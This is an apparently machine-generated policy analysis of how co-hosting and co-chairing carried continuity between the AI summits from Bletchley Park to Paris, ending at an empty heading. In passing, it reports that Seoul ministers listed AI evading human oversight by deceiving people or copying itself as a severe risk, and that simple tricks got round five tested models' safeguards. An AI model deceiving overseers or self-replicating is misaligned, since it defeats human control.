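# Co-hosting and co-chairing as a source of continuity between AI summits

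## The AI summits and the work a secretariat would do

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will hold the next in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no membership rules and no standing office. Each host assembles its own team, decides whom to invite and largely chooses the theme.

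Some of the promises made at the summits fall due long after the summit ends. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of companies that agreed at Seoul to present their risk management frameworks in Paris, nearly nine months later. The summits have no standing office to keep track of what companies and governments promised. A host whose summit is over has other business, and the next host may have had little to do with the promise. Several summits, however, have been led by two governments, one of which also led the previous summit or the next one. A government involved in consecutive summits could do part of the work of a standing office.

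| Summit | Date | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Next host named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | None | South Korea (as co-host of a small virtual summit), then France |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | United Kingdom, co-host | France, known since Bletchley Park |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India, co-chair | India |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | None for the summit as a whole | Switzerland for 2027, United Arab Emirates for 2028 |
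| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates, co-chair | United Arab Emirates, known since New Delhi |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Hosts have mostly volunteered. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a press release from the opening day at Bletchley Park, named South Korea and France as the next two hosts. In Paris, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would be happy to host the next summit, and the French presidency confirmed that it would, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). The Swiss government, in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), declared its interest almost eight months before the New Delhi summit. The intervals between summits have also grown, leaving more time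 to forget the previous one. They have gone from about six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva, based on the dates in digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

### What a secretariat does

Velasco and colleagues define a secretariat as a permanent administrative office that handles the daily running of an organisation or summit series. It arranges logistics, keeps in touch with participants, coordinates agendas and tracks commitments between meetings. It also keeps the records, because it is the one body present at every meeting, and it may run the procedure for choosing the next host. The AI summits still make do with an "ad hoc secretariat", according to an update of the memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). The G20 group of large economies gets some continuity from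 a troika, a coordinating group of the previous, current and next hosts.

Record-keeping and preparation are among the tasks that two governments with overlapping roles can take on more easily. A summit's declaration is public, but there is usually no public record of which delegation objected to which phrase, what a company agreed to by phone, or whom to call when a minister drops out. Officials who work on one summit and then help organise the next bring those records with them, or at least their memory of them. Velasco and colleagues warn that when the host does nearly everything, record-keeping becomes irregular and knowledge is lost.

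Hosts can pass on contacts in the same way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *The AI Seoul Summit* that Seoul followed the Bletchley Park invitation list, down to inviting China to the ministers' meeting only. Reusing the list meant that nobody had to make that delicate diplomatic decision again. Drawing up the list has since become a bigger task. Bletchley Park brought together 28 countries and the European Union, while Carnegie India (2025), the Indian centre of an American think tank, counted more than a hundred participating countries in 2025.

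Tracking commitments is harder. An overlapping government can put old promises on the new agenda, and the organisers at Seoul asked some participants to report on what they had done about their Bletchley Park commitments, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But the overlap covers only two summits. Tracking a promise with a three-year deadline takes a second government, and perhaps a third, that cares enough to continue the work. A government that tracks promises has also usually made some, which gives it a reason to go easy on the late ones. After New Delhi, the non-profit Partnership on AI offered in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track commitments from all four summits, which suggests that governments were not already keeping a public list.

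Having the next host co-chair the current summit can settle one succession in advance. India co-chaired one summit and then hosted the next, so participants knew where they would meet next, but the arrangement did not decide who should host after India.

### Co-hosts and co-chairs

A co-host helps organise a summit, while a co-chair helps preside over it and may or may not take part in the preparations.

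The AI Seoul Summit was both co-hosted and co-chaired. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used "co-host" for the British role in the whole summit and "co-chaired" for the leaders' session, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol presided together by video link. Hosting involved staff work, and the UK named two officials, Imran Shafi and Henry de Zoete, to lead its preparations in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The Paris summit had two chairs but only one host, at least on paper. A later *India France Joint Statement* from the Prime Minister's Office of India describes it as "hosted by France and co-chaired by" President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

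Press offices and newspapers use "co-host" and "co-chair" interchangeably. NDTV described India as "co-hosting" the Paris summit. For Geneva, Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) describes the Emirates as co-chair, while the Emirati outlet Aljundi (2026) describes Switzerland and the Emirates as co-hosts. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke only of working with the Emirates, Swissinfo (2026) reported. The label is therefore weak evidence of what a second government did. Whether that government had people preparing the meeting is better evidence, because a co-chair without them can attend and speak but may never see the preparatory work.

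In the Oxford Martin memo, which compares ways of choosing hosts, Velasco and colleagues credit joint hosting with "built-in continuity" and give Seoul as their example, the only one available in January 2025. De Zoete, one of the memo's four principal authors, had helped to run the Seoul summit, so the memo's judgement of it draws on inside knowledge but is partly an assessment of his own work. Seoul was also co-hosted by a government that had just held a summit, and what worked there may not work with a co-chair that has yet to hold one.

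### Staying on and joining early

An outgoing host that stays on as co-host, as the United Kingdom did for Seoul, brings its records and contacts. Because it announced the earlier promises as its own achievement, it would share the embarrassment if they came to nothing. That gives it a motive to ask awkward questions about progress at the next summit, but also to accept overly favourable answers. Its influence depends on the incoming host's patience, since it is now a guest.

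When an incoming host co-chairs the summit before its own, as India did in Paris and as the Emirates are to do in Geneva, its officials can see how a summit works before they have to run one. Its leader also meets the other leaders as a co-chair, which gives some weight to the invitations sent a year later. But co-chairing early creates no special obligation to earlier summits. India and the Emirates both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit's statement on AI risks, and they have the same obligations to it as any other signatory, with no special stake in its success.

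These arrangements are easy to confuse because both put one government at the head of two successive summits, but they may have opposite effects on continuity. A government planning its own summit has good reason to use the earlier one to introduce the themes it wants. The two summits will then resemble each other, and a careless observer will attribute the resemblance to institutional memory when the government was in fact promoting its own summit in advance.

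### Why a new host changes the agenda

A new host may not want the old agenda even if it receives a complete set of records. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains why in his theory of what chairs do in international negotiations.

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) gives three reasons why governments hand control of the negotiating process to a chair. When many governments negotiate over many issues, the agenda becomes too crowded or unstable to deal with. Governments also conceal what they would accept, and so miss agreements that would have suited them all. Sometimes the group needs one voice when dealing with outsiders. The chair therefore manages the agenda, brokers compromises and speaks for the group. To do this, the chair needs information the others lack, much of it from private talks with each delegation, and control over procedure, which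 Tallberg sums up as control over "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect".

But a chair can use the same powers for its own ends, because ordering an agenda means favoring some issues over others. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, distinguishes agenda-setting, which introduces new issues, from agenda-structuring, which gives more or less weight to existing ones, and agenda exclusion, which keeps issues off the agenda. A summit host can do all three without open conflict. For example, instead of repudiating a predecessor's promise, it can schedule only twenty minutes for it on the second afternoon.

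Tallberg expects governments that rotate the chair to allow each other a good deal of latitude, because everybody gets a turn, and he expects discontinuity to be the main worry. The AI summits fit this only roughly, because no government is sure of a turn, let alone a second one. That gives a host even more reason to make the most of its own summit. It pays for the event and wants results to show at home, while most of the credit for a successful promise from an earlier summit goes to somebody else.

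Tallberg argues that a chair has less room to steer where every party must consent. A summit host needs other governments to sign its declaration, but they do not vote on its programme or the summit's name. Chairs may also be restrained by a belief that they ought to be impartial. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg, 2002) treats the expectation of impartiality as another constraint that a self-interested chair must take into account. The later article sets out a rival theory in which chairs follow the norm because they think it right. That theory looks weaker for summits, where participants expect the host to have its own theme.

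There is good evidence from the European Union that attention shifts when the chair changes. Member states take turns presiding over the Council, where their ministers meet. Frank Häge's study *The Scheduling Power of the EU Council Presidency* measured how long the Council's working parties met on each policy area, month by month, from 1995 to 2014. A considerable part of the change in attention over time coincided with changes of presidency, even though each presidency inherits an agenda and has to coordinate its programme with others, and the Council has a permanent secretariat. The host of an AI summit inherits very little, so one should expect attention to shift at least as much between summits.

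A new host may thus drop an item because it knows too little about it or because it prefers something else. Overlap between hosts is a fair remedy for the lack of knowledge. Tallberg notes that chairs usually draw on expertise that secretariats have built up, and an experienced co-host can supply some of that. If the new host knows the item well and does not want it, a co-host can only argue for it. Tallberg mentions co-chairs who have an incentive to monitor each other, but as a safeguard for chairs whom the parties elect. A co-host would also bother to monitor the new host only if it still cared about the old promises.

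### Four grades of carry-over

Every host claims to build on the previous summit. The British government said this of Seoul, the French Foreign Ministry said it of Paris in *AI Action Summit*, and France and India said it jointly of New Delhi. The claim is easy to make, so a test of continuity needs other evidence.

Carry-over is the survival of a theme, a commitment, a participant list or a working method from one summit to the next. It has four grades, depending on whether the next summit's organisers drop the item, mention it, continue it, or have somebody report results on it. In an invented example, five governments promise at a summit to test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities and deliver the results within a year. The next summit opens after that year has passed.

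- **Dropped.** Neither the programme nor the declaration refers to the tests.
- **Mentioned.** The declaration "recalls" the promise in its opening lines, and nobody asks whether the tests took place.
- **Continued.** The five governments hold a session on the tests, add a second model and agree on a new deadline, but have no results to present.
- **Reported on with results.** Four governments present what they found, and the fifth admits that it never started.

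The admission counts towards the top grade because the grades measure whether anybody followed the promise long enough to find out what became of it, not whether everybody kept it. Some items cannot reach the top grade. An invitation list, for example, has no results, so the most a host can do is continue it.

A high grade counts in favour of shared hosting only if the item would probably not have survived without the overlap. Suppose that each of the five governments had given the tests to a national institute with its own budget and publication dates. The results would have come out whoever hosted the summit, and a co-host who read them aloud would deserve no credit. Now suppose that three of the five had let the work lapse, and that in the ninth month an official from the outgoing host, by then on the co-host's team, wrote to all five and reserved an hour of the programme for their results.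 Without her, the declaration might only have recalled the promise, so the overlap gets credit for the report.

One can say only that co-hosting probably helps continuity, because nobody can rerun a summit without the co-host to see what changes. Letters, named officials and programme items can show who kept a promise going. Comparing handovers also helps, but only one of those completed so far, from Seoul to Paris, had no shared host. Paris was also a far larger meeting with a broader agenda, so anything lost in that handover cannot be attributed to the lack of a shared host alone.

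## Bletchley Park to Seoul: the United Kingdom stays on as co-host

### A small virtual summit

On 1 November 2023, the opening day at Bletchley Park, the British government announced the next summit in two different ways. Its press release said that South Korea would "co-host a mini virtual summit" within six months, and that France would hold the next in-person summit in a year's time. In her speech that morning, published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, the technology secretary told delegates that South Korea would host the next summit, without mentioning a partner or saying it would be virtual. Reuters seems to have worked from the speech, since its two-sentence story in the Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023), also describes South Korea as hosting rather than co-hosting.

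The press release did not name South Korea's partner, but the Koreans knew it was the United Kingdom. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit* reported from a briefing on 7 November by the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, that Korea would run a "mini summit" jointly with the United Kingdom. A release dated the next day, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023) from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, also describes the two countries as co-hosts, although its subheading says that South Korea will "host". The arrangement had therefore not changed when both governments presented Seoul as a joint summit in April 2024. Both sides had understood it from the first week, and Reuters had reported a shortened version of it.

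The meeting itself did change. In November the Korean ministry expected a teleconference to review the results of Bletchley Park and discuss the agenda for "the second summit", meaning the French one. By April the plan included an afternoon of in-person talks among ministers in Seoul, and journalists were calling Seoul the second summit. France had meanwhile postponed its own meeting to 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), another Reuters story, so what had been planned as a check-in between two big summits became the only summit of 2024.

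Neither government explained in these announcements why they were sharing the role, but the UK had already committed itself to follow-up work. In the chair's statement from Bletchley Park, the UK government recorded that participants had raised more ambitious safety policies and would return to them at the Korean and French summits. It added that the UK "will act to progress the conclusions", which is easier for a government co-hosting the next summit. Relations between the two countries were also unusually warm. Later in November they signed a broad partnership covering defence, trade and technology, which the UK government published as *The Downing Street Accord* (2023). DIGIT reported that Donelan said at the time that the two countries were already working closely on the next summit.

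### Who ran what

The United Kingdom and South Korea chaired both sessions of the summit proper, and South Korea ran a third event by itself. The times below come from The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

| Event | Time in Seoul and form | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' session | 21 May 2024, 8:30 to 10 pm, by video | President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, co-chairs | Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science |
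| Ministers' session | 22 May, 2:20 to 5:40 pm, in person | Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, co-chairs | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Global Forum | 22 May, 9 am to 6 pm, in person | South Korea | Seoul AI Business Pledge |

Britain's role went beyond its prime minister's ninety minutes of participation. Besides the two officials leading its preparations, it sent Donelan to Seoul with a delegation. The Korean foreign minister thanked that delegation for its "tireless efforts" (Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks*), though such thanks are customary and suggest only that a delegation was there. South Korea provided the premises, and Cho's ministry hosted the welcome reception. It is less clear which government led the drafting of the declarations. On the eve of the summit, a Korean presidential aide said only that the participating countries were still consulting on the wording, according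 to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*.

The ministers had two topics, action on AI safety and "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs and misinformation. The UK government's programme lists both ministers as chairs of the whole session, so assigning the first topic to Britain and the second to South Korea would be a guess.

The AI Global Forum shows how a co-host can hold its own event without taking over the shared one. The Korean foreign ministry organised it in the same place as the ministers' session, and CSIS found that mostly the same people took part. It had a high-level roundtable in the morning and expert sessions in the afternoon, which the organisers streamed to the public. Cho traced the forum's purpose to a speech that Yoon gave in Paris in June 2023, five months before Bletchley Park. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible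 AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reported that 14 companies, six of them Korean, announced a pledge at the forum to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. The pledge was separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies had made at the summit the day before, and South Korea did not have to fit it into a text that also needed Britain's agreement.

### What came across from Bletchley Park

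#### Guests and format

When asked why China was missing from the leaders' session, a South Korean presidential official told the Asia Business Daily that the organisers had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the British summit, which confirms what CSIS observed about the invitation list. The leaders' list again consisted of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, along with South Korea and the heads of international organisations. The summit therefore opened with a meeting of ten mostly rich countries, although inclusivity was one of its goals.

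The Seoul summit kept Bletchley Park's two-day format but reversed the order of the meetings, with leaders on the first day and ministers on the second.

#### Promises by companies

In an April announcement, the UK government asked companies to report on their Bletchley Park promises, giving them about a month's notice. CSIS reports that company representatives described their safety measures to the leaders.

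The ninety-minute session left little time to check what the companies said. Daum News' *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* lists seven named companies among the expected guests, along with the national leaders, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Including the European Union, there were about twenty possible speakers, with about four and a half minutes each. That is enough time for a company to list its achievements, but not for much questioning. By the four grades of carry-over, the promises count as reported on, although the companies did the reporting themselves.

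The promise on testing had a better follow-up, though it happened outside the summit. At Bletchley Park, a group of governments and companies had agreed that governments should test the next generation of AI models before release. Shortly before Seoul, Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that examines advanced AI, published its first test results, according to *AI Seoul Summit* in the British trade publication Computer Weekly. None of the five unnamed models tested could carry out complex, lengthy tasks without human supervision, and simple tricks got round the safeguards of all five. Most summit promises produce less in six months, but the institute had its own staff and programme, so little of this progress was due to co-hosting.

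#### The texts

All the government documents from Seoul refer to Bletchley Park, mostly in passing. The leaders said in their Declaration that they were building on the work done there, though Computer Weekly judged that the Declaration mainly reiterated earlier commitments. In the Statement of Intent, the ten countries and the European Union acknowledged the outcome of the Bletchley session on safety testing and agreed to work towards a network linking their AI safety institutes. The ministers acknowledged "the achievements initiated" at Bletchley. The full texts are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

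The ministers went further than the leaders. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In Seoul the ministers said an AI system could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe without precautions, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit.

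The ministers continued the Bletchley agenda by turning a general worry into a task with a date. South Korea wanted this as well. Before the summit, a senior presidential official predicted "noticeable progress" on defining risks and how to assess them, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The ministers also noted the interim edition of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park, published in time for the summit, and looked forward to the final one.

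#### Signatures and China

Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, since only they took part in the leaders' session. The Ministerial Statement, signed by 27 countries and the European Union, is a fairer comparison with the Bletchley Declaration. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, 25 also signed the Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, while Mexico and New Zealand joined.

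Countries could sign the Ministerial Statement without attending, so the number of signatories overstates attendance at the summit. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' session, all of which had been at Bletchley Park. Nine countries that adopted the statement are not on that list, including Italy, Kenya, the Netherlands and both newcomers.

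China, by contrast, sent representatives to the ministers' session but did not sign the ministerial statement. The Independent and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported this, and China is missing from the official list of signatories. A later account, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says that Chinese representatives signed, which looks like a mistake. The British government instead stressed that China had attended in person and had discussed areas of collaboration ahead of the French summit. The co-hosts could easily repeat the earlier invitation to China, but they could not secure its signature again because each government decides afresh whether to agree.

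### What South Korea added

The British event was called the AI Safety Summit, and in November 2023 the Korean ministry was still using that name for the next one. By spring 2024 the next one had become the AI Seoul Summit, with innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The leaders' session still referred to the British event in its title, "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future".

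Korean officials claimed credit for the wider agenda. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that the British summit had focused on safety and the Korean one would expand the agenda. Yoon (2024) used almost the same words to the other leaders in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*. Afterwards, Cho said that "our country" had presented the direction of safety, innovation and inclusiveness, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*.

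South Korea had most of the vocabulary for the Seoul summit's goals before it became a host. In September 2023, before Bletchley Park, the Korean government published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation are also two of Seoul's three goals, and solidarity is close to the third, inclusivity. Yoon presented the document by video to the leaders at Bletchley Park. His office traced the ideas back further, to his speeches in New York in 2022 and Paris in 2023.

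British statements described the three goals as shared. The UK government listed them as priorities on which countries and companies should converge. Sunak and Yoon presented them jointly in a newspaper article the day before the summit, which The Asia Business Daily summarised in *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*. The evidence still suggests that the goals came from South Korea, but much of it consists of officials praising their own president, and it includes no draft or letter that would settle who proposed the words first.

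Britain had little reason to object to a broader agenda. Its April announcement described innovation as a particular focus of its AI policy. A broader agenda also gave it an answer to critics in industry and civil society who, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, had complained that Bletchley Park paid too much attention to speculative future dangers and too little to existing harms. *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart of* (2024), a comment from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, welcomed the chance to move beyond a "narrow but important focus on safety".

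The record is clearer for one smaller item, low-power AI chips. According to the Korean ministry, other countries at Bletchley Park encouraged South Korea, as the next host, to look for additional agenda items, and Lee spoke about the need for AI chips that use less power. Six months later the ministers' session discussed AI's energy consumption, and the Ministerial Statement encouraged the use of low-power chips. In his closing remarks, Lee promised to share successful examples of them. The statement's paragraph on chips is the best-documented Korean contribution to the summit and the one with the most obvious commercial use at home, since South Korea is a major chip producer.

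Tallberg would expect a chair to introduce issues and give them weight in this way. The presidential office said openly that it hoped the summit would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, the "AI G3".

But the additions did not push safety out of the programme. Son (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*, reported that Wang expected the leaders to concentrate on risks and side effects. In the Ministerial Statement, safety comes first and has six paragraphs, against four for innovation and three for inclusivity. The safety part also led to a task with a deadline, the proposals on thresholds, whereas the paragraphs on the other two goals mostly offer recognition, encouragement and support. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that new topics diluted what had made the British summit distinctive. That complaint is stronger for the series than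 for Seoul, because a later host can demote one goal among three much more easily than it can abolish the only one.

### Why so much survived

Continuity was strong, but co-hosting was only one of several reasons for it. Sunak had promised a summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology, and after so short a gap the promises from Bletchley Park were still fresh. An interim edition of the scientific report was due, and governments that had just announced safety institutes wanted to talk about them. Any competent host would have inherited much of the agenda.

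Sunak and Donelan also led for Britain at both summits, and Yoon and Lee took part in both for South Korea. The British ministers had put their names to the Bletchley agreements and spoke of them as their own. In the closing press release, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan called the Seoul agreements "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" and spoke of the "Bletchley Effect". Lee told the Korean press that he hoped for a "Seoul Effect". If a new British government had taken office that winter, it might have stayed on as co-host but lost interest in the work.

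Another explanation is British expertise. Britain would have had officials who had run a summit, an institute that tested AI models, and contacts at AI companies even if it had not co-hosted the Seoul summit. But as only a participant, it would have had less reason to assign senior officials to another country's summit and less right to propose sessions. Co-hosting therefore deserves some credit for bringing this expertise to Seoul.

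South Korea also had its own reasons to continue the safety work. In November 2023 its science ministry said it would consider safety testing and research institutes carefully, since these were new topics from the first summit. At Seoul, Yoon announced plans for a Korean AI safety institute. A summit under South Korea alone would probably have kept safety on the agenda and noted the scientific report, but it is less certain that it would have asked companies to account for promises they had made to another government at Bletchley Park.

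A shared wish to follow up on Bletchley Park may also explain both the co-hosting and the continuity. The two governments conceived the mini summit as an interim review, and bringing in the British was a sensible way to organise one. Seoul thus shows that co-hosting works when both hosts already want to continue, but it is weak evidence that a co-host can hold a reluctant host to an old agenda. South Korea willingly kept the British goals and added its own.

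### The lower profile

Three weeks before the summit, Reuters reported that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend than at Bletchley Park. The European Union's three main technology regulators were not going. Canada and the Netherlands said they would not attend, and Brazil had a scheduling conflict with a G20 event it was hosting. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had declined because an injury made flying difficult. *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, published by Fast Company Middle East, treated the lower attendance as proof that the movement was over. In that article, Igor Szpotakowski, who studies AI law at Newcastle University, said other leaders apparently did not consider the British and South Korean governments influential enough.

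Some of the expected absentees did take part. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, joined the leaders' session, and the Japanese list for the ministers' session includes both Canada and Google DeepMind, which had declined to confirm its attendance. The Netherlands signed the Ministerial Statement, but Brazil did not.

The organisers replied that they had always billed Seoul as a mini summit ahead of the next full gathering. A British spokesperson told Reuters that it would build on the momentum of Bletchley Park and deliver further progress. CSIS largely accepted this defence, saying that lower attendance was to be expected at such an event and that the growth in safety institutes was a substantive result. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, later called Seoul the "interim" summit and credited it with advancing Bletchley Park's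 aims.

The reply is partly fair. A summit's size is a poor measure of how much work it carries forward, and a modest working meeting may suit that purpose better than a high-profile one. But the drawback of naming hosts two summits ahead was that invitees knew in November 2023 that a larger in-person summit would follow Seoul, and some chose to wait for it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Reuters it was concentrating on Paris.

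A more serious criticism is that Seoul may have repeated a fault of the first summit. Campaigners had objected that Bletchley Park gave trade unions and civil society too small a part, and Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that Seoul had not necessarily remedied this. An experienced co-host brings its habits as well as its contacts, and it is badly placed to notice the faults of a summit it ran itself.

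Lee said he would carry the achievements of both summits forward to France. The companies' safety frameworks and the ministers' proposals on risk thresholds were due before the French summit, which neither South Korea nor the United Kingdom would chair.

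## Seoul to Paris: a handover without a shared host

France had known since Bletchley Park that it would host the third summit, which gave it fifteen months to prepare. It had taken part in both earlier summits and signed their main texts. India, its co-chair in Paris, had also attended both, but neither government had run either of them.

### Who prepared the summit

A French team did most of the work of preparing the Paris summit, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and five thematic envoys coordinated the content, while a secretariat created for the occasion organised the meeting. A steering committee, which met five times, gave general guidance. Its members represented some 40 countries and international institutions, as well as universities, companies and civil society. India sat on the committee and all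 five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance.

No public evidence shows that the United Kingdom or South Korea had a formal role in organising the Paris summit. The French organisers credited both governments with creating momentum, but their press kit does not list the members of the steering committee, so either country may have had a seat. Australia, which has never hosted a summit, had one, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The committee had forty seats and met five times, so holding a seat was a much smaller role than co-hosting.

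Britain's part in the working groups is better documented. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2024, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark (2024) said that the United Kingdom belonged to all five groups. She added that France had outlined the five tracks and that she would share details of the agenda "as and when they become available". British officials, who had been preparing the Seoul programme with the Koreans five months earlier, were now waiting for details of the French one.

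Britain also did some preparatory work of its own. In November 2024 its AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, held a conference on the safety promises companies had made at Seoul. The UK government presented it as a chance for companies to refine their plans before Paris. A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues noted in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the conference was one of the official events leading up to Paris.

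South Korea seems to have attended the Paris summit as an ordinary participant. According to the Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, was the country's chief delegate. He spoke in one session about AI's growing use of electricity and met his American, European and Singaporean counterparts.

### From safety to action

The Paris summit's name was settled before the Seoul summit ended. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders, including Sunak and Yoon, said they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit", a title without the word "safety". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as the adoption of AI and calls the change a significant shift from the earlier focus on safety.

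At a committee hearing on 5 February 2025, Bouverot described the purpose to French members of parliament in similar terms (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She wanted to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate policy and education. She also had a "clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. As Tallberg would expect of a chair, her opening statement covered jobs, energy and open-source software, but not the severe risks that had occupied the ministers in Seoul.

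The Paris programme had five tracks, on global governance, trust in AI, innovation and culture, the future of work, and AI in the public interest. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley Park and one of three goals at Seoul. In Paris it was part of the trust track, which also covered cybersecurity, disinformation, ethics and discrimination.

That is a steep demotion, but the trust group was still substantial. According to the AI Action Summit's press kit, it brought together more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. The Australian government describes its task as improving what the first two summits had set up, including the network of safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. The network also held its second meeting in Paris during the summit. Officials who worked on safety could therefore carry on much as before,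 as long as their work did not need the leaders' attention.

The Paris summit was larger than the two before it. Bletchley Park had 28 countries, and the UK government's list for Seoul has 20. Counts for Paris range from 87 in the Asia Business Daily to "over 100" in the summit's own statement. The higher figure may include countries represented only by companies or campaigners. The French also arranged a scientific conference, a cultural weekend, a business day and about a hundred side events around the two official days.

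### The Paris statement and the Seoul texts

Leaders and ministers issued separate texts in Seoul. The main text in Paris was the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Comparing it only with the leaders' Seoul Declaration would be misleading, because most of the detail on severe risks was in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

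| | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier summits | "Building on" Bletchley Park, in the second of nine paragraphs | Acknowledgement of Bletchley Park's achievements, in the preamble | Praise for Bletchley Park and Seoul, in the fifth of six paragraphs |
| Severe risks | Special responsibility of frontier AI developers, but no specific dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | No mention |
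| Next tasks for governments | Safety institutes and a network to link them | Common testing guidelines, and proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | A platform for public interest AI, observatories for energy and jobs, and support for new UN bodies |
| Next summit in the series | Paris | Paris | No mention |

#### Earlier summits

The Paris signatories commended the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, which counts as a mention on the four-grade scale of carry-over. The statement also kept a smaller practice unchanged. A note at its head limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

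One sentence in the Paris text suggests that its drafters had forgotten part of the Seoul summit. It describes the Paris talks on AI and energy as the first at a summit, and the first to include companies and other groups. But ministers in Seoul had discussed energy use, with Google DeepMind among the participants. The French may have meant that nobody had discussed the subject fully before. South Korea had low-power chips to promote and, as a co-host, would probably have asked them to rephrase the sentence. It was only a participant in Paris, and it signed the text with the sentence in it.

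#### Severe risks

The Paris statement does not use the word "frontier" or mention weapons, loss of human control or safety institutes. Signatories promised only to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning mainly disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. They also listed safety, along with ethics and security, among the qualities AI should have.

The clearest loss is the Seoul ministers' plan to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the French summit. The British government had presented this plan as the first agreement of its kind. The Paris signatories neither presented proposals nor set a new date, so the plan can be considered dropped from the leaders' text. Some related work may have continued in the trust group, since the press kit included a promise of results on serious risks from malicious use.

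France had signed the promise on thresholds nine months earlier, so a poor handover is very unlikely to explain why it left the item out. A British or Korean co-host could have objected, but France already knew about the promise and preferred other subjects.

#### What governments should do next

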